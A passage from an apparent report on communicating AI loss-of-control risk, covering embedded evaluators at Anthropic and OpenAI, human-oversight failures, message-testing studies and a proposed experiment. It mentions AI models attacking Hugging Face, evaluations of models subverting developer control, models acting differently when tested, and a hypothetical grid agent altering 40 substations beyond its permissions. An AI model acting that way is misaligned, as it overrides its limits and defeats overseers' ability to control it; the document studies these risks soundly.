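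The first were from METR, the nonprofit that also investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's evaluators were at Anthropic for about eleven weeks, until 29 October, and worked the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

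Some of METR's findings were awkward for Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR also had access to a private version of that risk report. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain, a difference nobody could have noticed from the public report alone. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above two "seems plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's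 indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Readers still can't check much of METR's reasoning. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic had no veto over what METR published but could redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to reveal that there were redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is far better than silent editing, but the public now has to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

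Critics doubt that METR deserves that trust. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably fail the independence rules for accountants.

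Gyges wrote this in September, and METR's November findings make it less likely that METR is lenient with Anthropic. The bigger problem is that METR lacks authority. It can only publish, whereas a bank supervisor can order a bank to change what it does. METR's November assessment also provides little evidence about loss of control. It estimates how fast Anthropic's models are improving and how much AI contributes to that, and a company could know both figures exactly and still be unable to stop a misbehaving model.

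Anthropic's second evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, has a more obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic will pay it to test its models and safeguards, although Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but it has a business relationship to protect. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet. There are also no standards for what such evaluators may see or how they should report it, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The six tests also leave out evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests, which Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says matter as well as access (EconoTimes (2026), in *Anthropic Gives Six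 METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*).

OpenAI's programme is more directly about control. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations. One is Apollo Research, whose team of six will spend four months there. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out its questions:

- Does training encourage models to subvert their developers' control?
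- Can tests provoke models into subversion?
- Does it happen when OpenAI uses the models internally?
- Could anyone detect the reasoning behind it?

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial, error and reward. Transluce will spend six weeks studying how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will analyse the models' inner workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

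Evaluators learn more by being present during development than by testing a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it happened much earlier.

The agreement with Apollo partly protects unfavourable findings. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for removals merely because a finding makes the company look bad. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

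OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay is sensible for a security flaw that hackers could exploit, but it also means the public may hear of a failure only when the company can announce the repair alongside it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that AI safety researchers think OpenAI's new safety programme falls far short of this. Mowshowitz agrees, but is glad that credible organisations are doing useful work that nobody forced OpenAI to accept.

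### Auditors, a ban and two declarations

Outside auditing of AI companies under the White House's accord is still mostly a plan. The companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, and its voluntary commitments include working with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check. Companies that choose their own auditors could also pick lenient ones.

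California's action against Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is different because nobody staged it. On 11 November the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

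A system can have a good safety record and still escape control in a particular situation. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Even if that figure is right, a car that tries to drive around the police isn't doing what people want.

The ban demonstrated democratic control, since a state government limited where Waymo could use its AI. It worked because Waymo complied and the cars respond to Waymo. It is little evidence of whether anyone could stop a system that resisted its operator.

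The American and Chinese statements endorse human control of AI but don't demonstrate it. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But this agreement didn't appear in any written statement from the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

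Declarations like these have some value, because other governments and voters can later accuse a leader of breaking a public promise. But outsiders can rarely see how an army uses AI, and the person "involved" in a decision could be a general who weighs the evidence or a junior officer who presses a button.

### Overseers who can't catch the mistake

Seeing a person in charge is reassuring only if that person can spot errors. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that rely on human overseers. Some restrict fully automated decisions. Others require that officials be able to overrule the computer, or that their involvement be "meaningful".

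Green concludes from earlier research that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. They often follow an algorithm's wrong answers and overrule its correct ones, and explanations of how it reached an answer don't reliably help. The policies can even do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who checks it. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that people can oversee it properly, and submit the justification and evidence to public review.

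The same problem arises when people supervise AI that acts for them. In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024), 300 Americans each imagined a situation such as answering their mother's questions about work or posting on Facebook as a therapist. They wrote their own message, then read an AI agent's message that revealed sensitive information, such as a company's confidential plans or a patient's progress. They said which message they preferred, or that both were good. The researchers pointed out the sensitive details only afterwards, and then asked how harmful revealing them would be.

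By participants' own later judgement, the messages they wrote themselves contained 15.7% of the possible harmful disclosures. The figure would have been 38.4% if everyone who preferred the agent's message had sent it, and 55.0% if those who liked both messages had also sent the agent's. Only 28.3% of participants chose their own, safer message and mentioned privacy as a reason. Others chose the safer message for unrelated reasons, such as its personal tone.

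The study is a hard test of human oversight. Zhang and colleagues picked messages that leaked information, and the situations were imaginary, so people may be more careful with their own secrets. Nobody had told participants to look for leaks either, but an overseer often won't know which kind of mistake to look for.

Experts can miss mistakes too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assessed breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, the most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time. When it was wrong, they were right 46% of the time, and the least experienced were right only 20% of the time.

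Human oversight can still be useful, but a company that wants to demonstrate it should test the overseer as well as the AI. Airports do this by inserting images of fake weapons into luggage scans and recording how many the security staff find. An AI company could similarly plant errors in its agents' work and publish the share that its reviewers caught, which would show much more than a photograph of a reviewer at a desk.

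### Someone to take the blame

Sometimes the main effect of having a person in charge is that there is someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator absorbs the blame, protecting the reputation of the technology and its makers.

One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room made it look closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Many people still blamed the operators, who had acted on misleading information.

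In a more recent case, one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had also set the car's built-in emergency braking to be off whenever Uber's own software was driving. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was there to take over if something went wrong, but had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

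Vasquez had failed to watch the road, so the blame was partly fair. But it is hard to stay alert for hours in a car that nearly always drives itself, and Uber had designed a system that depended on a driver doing so. Before the crash, the safety driver would have looked like evidence of human control.

In Longoni and colleagues' experiments, people who blamed an algorithm hardly thought about who had bought it and set it up. Elish describes a situation where people blame a human instead, but the managers and designers may still escape attention.

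Anyone who hears that "a human makes the final decision" can ask how much time that person has, what information they see, and what happens to them if they say no. An official who has ten seconds per case, and whose manager complains about every delay, has the authority to stop a mistake but little chance of doing so.

A demonstration that tests the AI itself can also mislead, because a model that detects signs of a test may behave differently than it would in real use.

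### Precautions that raise concern

Even an honest, well-designed demonstration might make people more worried. *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception* (Wiedemann and Schütz, 2005) reports experiments on the electromagnetic fields produced by mobile phones and their masts, which some people fear are bad for their health. The experiments varied whether participants read about precautions meant to protect the public. Reading about them could make people think the risk was greater, and could also lower their trust in how well the authorities were protecting public health.

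A likely reason is that people treat a precaution as evidence of danger. If a government keeps phone masts away from schools, parents may conclude that it knows of a danger, even if it is only being careful.

Later research suggests the effect is weaker than it first seemed. Wiedemann, Schütz and colleagues ran a similar experiment in nine countries (*When Precaution Creates Misunderstandings*, 2013). The results differed between countries and only partly supported the idea that hearing about precautions increases perceived risk, but they gave no support to the idea that it calms people.

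The effect may be smaller for AI. Someone who had never worried about phone masts could learn from a precaution that the authorities thought there might be a risk. But company heads have already warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction, so people would learn less from news of an off switch. Participants in the phone experiments also only read about precautions and didn't see anyone use them successfully.

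In Slovic's study of a nuclear plant, the most reassuring news was about a precaution, a local board with the power to close the plant. People already knew that nuclear power could be dangerous, so they may have learned less about the danger than about who could act on it. If so, demonstrations of control should most reassure people who already fear losing control of AI. They could alarm someone who mainly worries about jobs or deepfakes and has never considered that a system might resist being switched off.

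A demonstration could also increase one worry while reducing another. The fear of losing control combines two expectations, that an AI system will act against people's wishes and that they won't be able to stop it. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that a system will misbehave and, if it does, a 50% chance that nobody can stop it. For her, the chance of losing control is 5%. After watching engineers stop a misbehaving system, she raises her estimate of the chance of misbehaviour to 20% but lowers her estimate of the chance that engineers would fail to stop it to 10%. Her estimate of the chance of losing control falls to 2%. If a survey asked only how worried she was about AI misbehaving, the demonstration would appear to have failed.

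No experiment seems to have measured these two expectations separately, before and after people see someone control an AI system. Until one does, the phone research is a reason for companies and governments not to assume that showing their precautions will calm people.

### When a demonstration fails

An AI company could take all this as a reason to run its tests privately, because a public drill might worry people even if it succeeded and would almost certainly worry them if it failed.

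But a demonstration can inform people as well as calm them. A company's customers, its neighbours and the legislators who might regulate it are better off knowing if it can't control its agents. They can learn even more from a failed drill than from a successful one. In the earlier example with the harder drill, a pass raised the chance that the company had control from 50% to 76%, while a failure would have cut it to about 7%.

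A drill can demonstrate human control of AI only if people can interpret the result. A company that holds a difficult drill and admits that it failed may look worse than a competitor that has never held one, even if the competitor has less control. If the public punishes the honest company, others will learn not to disclose their failures. A regulator could reduce that problem by requiring every company to hold the same drill and publish the result.

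People may also be right to become more worried. Californians who heard that a driverless taxi had tried to get around the police learned both that the cars had a real fault and that their state could order them off the freeway.

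## Which communication strategies does the evidence support?

People who talk to the public about AI have different goals. A regulator may want to calm people after an accident, a scientist may want to inform their judgement, and a campaigner may want to mobilise them to sign a petition or change their vote. Talking about concrete harms such as job losses looks like the best way to mobilise people, although most of the evidence is about what people say would move them. Nobody has yet shown that any strategy makes people less afraid of losing control of AI.

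### Calming, informing and mobilising

A message can achieve one of these aims and defeat another. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) contains an example. The firm, which advises Democrats, tested more than 1,000 political videos to measure how much each raised support for the party. Populist videos about AI did better than videos on other topics. In one sample script, the speaker cites a projection that AI will eliminate 75% of Americans' jobs within five years. The firm's slides give no source for this projection, so viewers may end up more ready to vote but worse informed.

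Accurate information can also make people more afraid. Someone who learns that experts disagree about whether people could stop a highly capable AI system has good reason to worry more. Calming people can weaken their demands for change. A voter who watches a successful shutdown test might see no need for a law requiring companies to run such tests.

Communicators therefore need to choose an aim before choosing their words. Calming people is a good aim only if they overestimate the danger. Four strategies are common.

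| Strategy | Best case | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Warn of extinction | Many experts think the danger is real, and a long argument can change minds | Most people find it remote, and it gives them little to do |
| Speak of concrete harms | People already care about jobs and children | The laws that result may do nothing to prevent loss of control |
| Reassure | It is quick and can correct a mistaken fear | The audience has to trust the speaker |
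| Demonstrate control | It gives people evidence to judge | It is slow and may fail, and its effect on fear is unknown |

### Extinction, or jobs and children?

The main evidence for talking about concrete harms is in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025). In October 2025, they asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

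Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating every message highly.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons did moderately well. People more often picked the other three themes as least compelling, and existential risk came last. It ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among 18-to-24-year-olds. The low score for mental health was largely due to one message about an AI therapist making its user doubt what was real.

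The scores are relative, so one theme had to come last even if all 18 messages would have moved people. Participants also didn't actually sign anything. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. So the theme people find most compelling may not be the one that gets them to write to a politician.

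The size of a disaster can't explain the low score for existential risk, because weapons of mass destruction could also kill enormous numbers of people. The scores may differ because weapons involve people misusing AI, which worried more Americans than autonomous AI did in Quinnipiac's forced-choice question. The six themes did not include policy failure.

The same paper draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. AI ranked low among the problems people thought important, but 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Among parents, 69% worried about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI.

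In several polls that the paper cites, around 60% of respondents were concerned about loss of control. So although people lack interest in messages about extinction, they may still worry about losing control and not see what they could do about it.

The researchers also sorted respondents into 20 groups according to their views, and recommend that campaigners start with two of them. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI a lot and worry about their own jobs. "World Guardians" are older and better off, and worry more about society. In focus groups, Tech-Positive Urbanites described the threat to jobs as part of a wider loss of control. One participant from Illinois complained that "tech bros" only see dollar signs. This sounds more like a wish for democratic control than a fear of runaway machines, and a message about jobs could appeal to that wish.

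Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction might fail:

- People avoid reminders of death. According to terror management theory, they defend themselves by dismissing the message and holding on to what they already believe.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so they find it hard to believe that AI could improve as fast as some scenarios suggest.
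- People engage more easily with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested these explanations for AI. The first is the weakest. In a project called Many Labs 4, 21 laboratories repeated one of the theory's best-known experiments and failed to reproduce the result, although defenders of the theory dispute the analysis. The paper's own data on Google searches also fit the theory badly. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed low for years, but searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply in August 2025 after news reports about the death of a 16-year-old boy, even though those reports were also reminders of death. Personal relevance is a better explanation, since any parent can imagine losing a child.

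Making a distant risk feel personal doesn't always change what people want done about it. In two experiments in *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), participants spent about six minutes writing a story with an AI system about how cuts to science funding or a cyberattack on satellites might affect their own lives. Compared with reading an expert's story, this made both problems feel closer, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Support for action on satellites rose by 0.54 standard deviations, but support for science funding rose by only 0.16. Neither experiment was about AI risk, but they suggest that a campaigner who made loss of control feel personal would still have to check whether that increased support for a policy.

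Two of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk. The others work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All of them want action against catastrophic risks, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction messages to do badly, but they have an interest in the strategy they recommend.

That strategy depends on public anger about chatbots and suicide leading to compulsory testing, independent audits and legal liability, which could later help to prevent a catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues hope this will happen but admit that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots. Age limits might protect children, but they wouldn't help anyone stop a system that resists being switched off.

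Campaigners may not have to choose. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, reading about existential risks didn't reliably make people less concerned about immediate ones.

### A talk at Harvard

Trippenbach and colleagues mention "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" as the kind of message people are likely to dismiss. Four months later, a Harvard talk about the book of that name seems to have persuaded part of its audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's views before and after the event. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions.

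People estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The table shows how their estimates changed, grouped by how much they already knew about the arguments.

| Knew about the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
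| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone, including one person who knew nothing | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 |

The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and most people didn't change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the effect because people chose between ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another.

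The audience was also unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters asked about the same statement in 2023. Only 89 of the roughly 180 people present completed both surveys, and some who weren't convinced may have left without filling in the second. There was no comparison group or later follow-up, and people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel some pressure to agree.

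The question about extinction also asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Someone who expects governments to step in and prevent the disaster could therefore give a high answer, so the answers can't show how likely people thought policy failure or extinction was.

The Harvard survey and the message test don't really contradict each other, since a person might ignore a one-sentence warning of extinction but take the same idea seriously after an hour-long talk. Campaigners can't easily rely on such talks, though, because most people will never attend one.

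### After the summer of 2026

Both studies were done before the break-ins became public and before the sharp debate of September 2026. That month, people in the AI industry were warning that AI could exterminate humanity within the decade (Brown, 2026, *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*). In October, more than half of US voters said they opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). Warnings of extinction might do better in a message test now than they did in 2025, although opposing something in a survey is easier than campaigning against it.

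The themes in that test may also overlap more than they seem to. Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation concerned with AI and jobs, took the September warnings about extinction as a message about children. She read them just after dropping off her children at school, and told CNN, "I immediately reacted to it as a mother" (Shammas, 2026, *Parents confront a new fear*).

A real incident may persuade people who don't trust warnings. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August, in which participants used a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The second script replaced them with an account of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's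 models. Most participants hadn't heard of the attack. Many were horrified, and catastrophic risks now seemed plausible to them.

This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script between the rounds and didn't randomly assign people to hear one version. The result does fit what Lakshya Jain, who reported the June poll of voters, expects to happen with AI. The Argument reports his comparison with abortion. Polls showed beforehand that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but they didn't show how badly Republicans would suffer once it happened.

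People in the focus groups also supported specific measures, such as incident reports and a "kill switch" for companies to use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives preferred these to "more regulation" in general because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them incompetently. "Who's regulating the regulators?" one woman asked. Campaigners for a law may therefore not need to frighten people about extinction first, but they do need to explain who will enforce the law.

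People may fear AI without knowing whom to press for change. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, people who read the warning about catastrophic risks became no more likely to hold developers responsible when AI caused harm.

### Reassurance and demonstration

Leaders who try to reassure the public about AI start with little trust. In a March 2026 Blue Rose Research survey, only 26% of Americans trusted leaders in government and the technology industry who say that AI will not cause widespread job losses, while 67% distrusted them. More people (36%) trusted the promise that AI would bring economic gains for everyone, but 56% distrusted it.

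Enthusiastic messages about AI also divide people. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* tested statements by public figures. About a third of US voters agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that AI may be the best thing civilisation has ever created and that developing it is a moral duty. Almost as many disagreed. A statement that AI undermines working people and puts a rich elite in power won much more support.

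Reassurance still makes sense when people have a specific, mistaken fear. If they fear that a system is running, for example, a regulator who has confirmed that it is switched off should say so at once, since waiting for a public test would leave them afraid for no reason.

Nobody has measured how demonstrating human control affects fear, so the case for doing it rests mostly on inference. But a demonstration that meets the six tests can inform people even if it leaves them worried.

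Communicators can also name a policy failure and its remedy, which polls suggest would address a common worry. Blue Rose Research found that 79% of Americans were concerned that the government has no plan to protect workers from AI job losses, compared with 56% who were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI within a year.

### One accident, three statements

Suppose an electricity company uses an AI agent to run part of its network. The agent changes the settings at 40 substations it has no permission to touch. Staff take 50 minutes to cut off its access, but nobody loses power. The company's licence required it to block the agent from those substations, but the company hadn't done so and the regulator had never checked.

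Three weeks later, the regulator has to explain what happened. It could issue a reassuring statement:

> The public is safe. Our experts have examined the company's systems and are confident that staff can now shut down the agent within five minutes. Incidents like this are extremely rare. People can rely on their electricity supply and have no reason to worry.

It could name the policy failure and the remedy:

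> The company's licence required it to keep the agent out of these substations. It broke that rule, and we failed to check. Our inspectors will now test every company's limits on its agent before the company can use it, and again each year without warning. Any company that fails must switch its agent off.

Or it could report a witnessed shutdown test:

> The company said its staff could shut down the agent within five minutes. Last week, independent engineers tested this ten times without warning, while the agent ran a full copy of the network. Staff succeeded every time. The slowest shutdown took four minutes. The engineers have published all their records.

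The reassuring statement addresses the fear of losing control and the more practical fear of a power cut, but people have to take it on trust. It leaves out the missed inspection, and if a journalist later finds out about that, people may wonder what else the regulator has left out.

The admission of failure addresses the fear of policy failure by explaining which rule the company broke, who should have noticed and what will change. Some people may trust the regulator less after learning of its mistake, while others may trust it more for admitting it. The admission gives no evidence that staff could stop the agent next time.

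The report of the test answers the fear that people can't stop an AI system. It doesn't explain why the agent went beyond its limits, and it covers only one agent at one company. The agent might also behave differently if it detects that the network is a copy. Most people would only read about the test, so they'd still have to trust the regulator and the engineers to describe it honestly. Inviting journalists to film the test would help a little.

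A real regulator could combine these strategies. On the first morning, it could say that the agent was off and nobody had lost power, if it had checked both facts. It could admit the missed inspection as soon as it knew about it, and report a shutdown test once engineers had run one. But researchers would have to test each statement separately to learn its effect.

### How to test them

Everyone in the experiment would first read the same news report about the accident, including the missed inspection. A computer would then randomly assign each person to one of five groups. Three groups would each read one of the regulator's statements. A fourth would read a neutral text of the same length about how electricity networks work. The fifth would read about a failed shutdown test in which staff missed the five-minute target in four of the ten attempts.

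The most important comparison is between the reassuring statement and the successful test. People learn from both that staff can shut down the agent within five minutes, but only the test includes evidence. If fear is lower in the test group, that would support demonstrating control rather than only asserting it.

All five groups would then answer the same questions:

- Trust: is the regulator honest, and is it competent?
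- Fear: how worried are they, how likely is the agent to exceed its limits again, and could people stop it in time?
- Understanding: does the statement they read show that other companies could stop their agents? (It doesn't, in any of the groups.)
- Action: would they like to send a message to their representative about compulsory shutdown tests? The researchers would count how many people actually sent one.

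Four weeks later, the same people would answer the questions again, to show whether any effect had lasted. They would then read that an agent at another company had exceeded its limits. Their answers after reading this would show whether reassurance had left people more disappointed than the other statements had.

The groups would have to be large. Suppose 40% of those who read the reassuring statement think people could stop the agent in time, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real rise to 45% among those who read about the successful test, using the usual 5% threshold for significance.

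The difference between the two percentages will vary by chance from one experiment to the next. With *n* people in each group, its standard error, which measures that variation, is the square root of (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ *n*. A difference counts as significant if it is at least 1.960 standard errors from zero. To get such a result 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.842 standard errors larger, or 2.802 in total. Setting 2.802 standard errors equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives:

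*n* = 2.802² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ 0.05² = 7.85 × 0.4875 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,530

Five groups of 1,530 people total 7,650. If three in ten didn't return after four weeks, the researchers would need to recruit about 10,930, roughly as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their three experiments together. With 100 people per group, they could reliably detect a rise from 40% only if it reached about 59%. A small experiment that found no difference would therefore be weak evidence that demonstrations don't work.

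The researchers should also name their main comparison and main question in advance, because five groups allow ten comparisons on every question and some would look significant by chance.

The group that reads about the failed test shows whether people respond to the result or only to the fact that a test was held. This group should be more worried than the group that reads about the successful test, because in the failed test staff couldn't reliably stop the agent. If both groups became equally calm, that would mean a test reassures people whatever its result, and a company could calm the public with a test that proved nothing.
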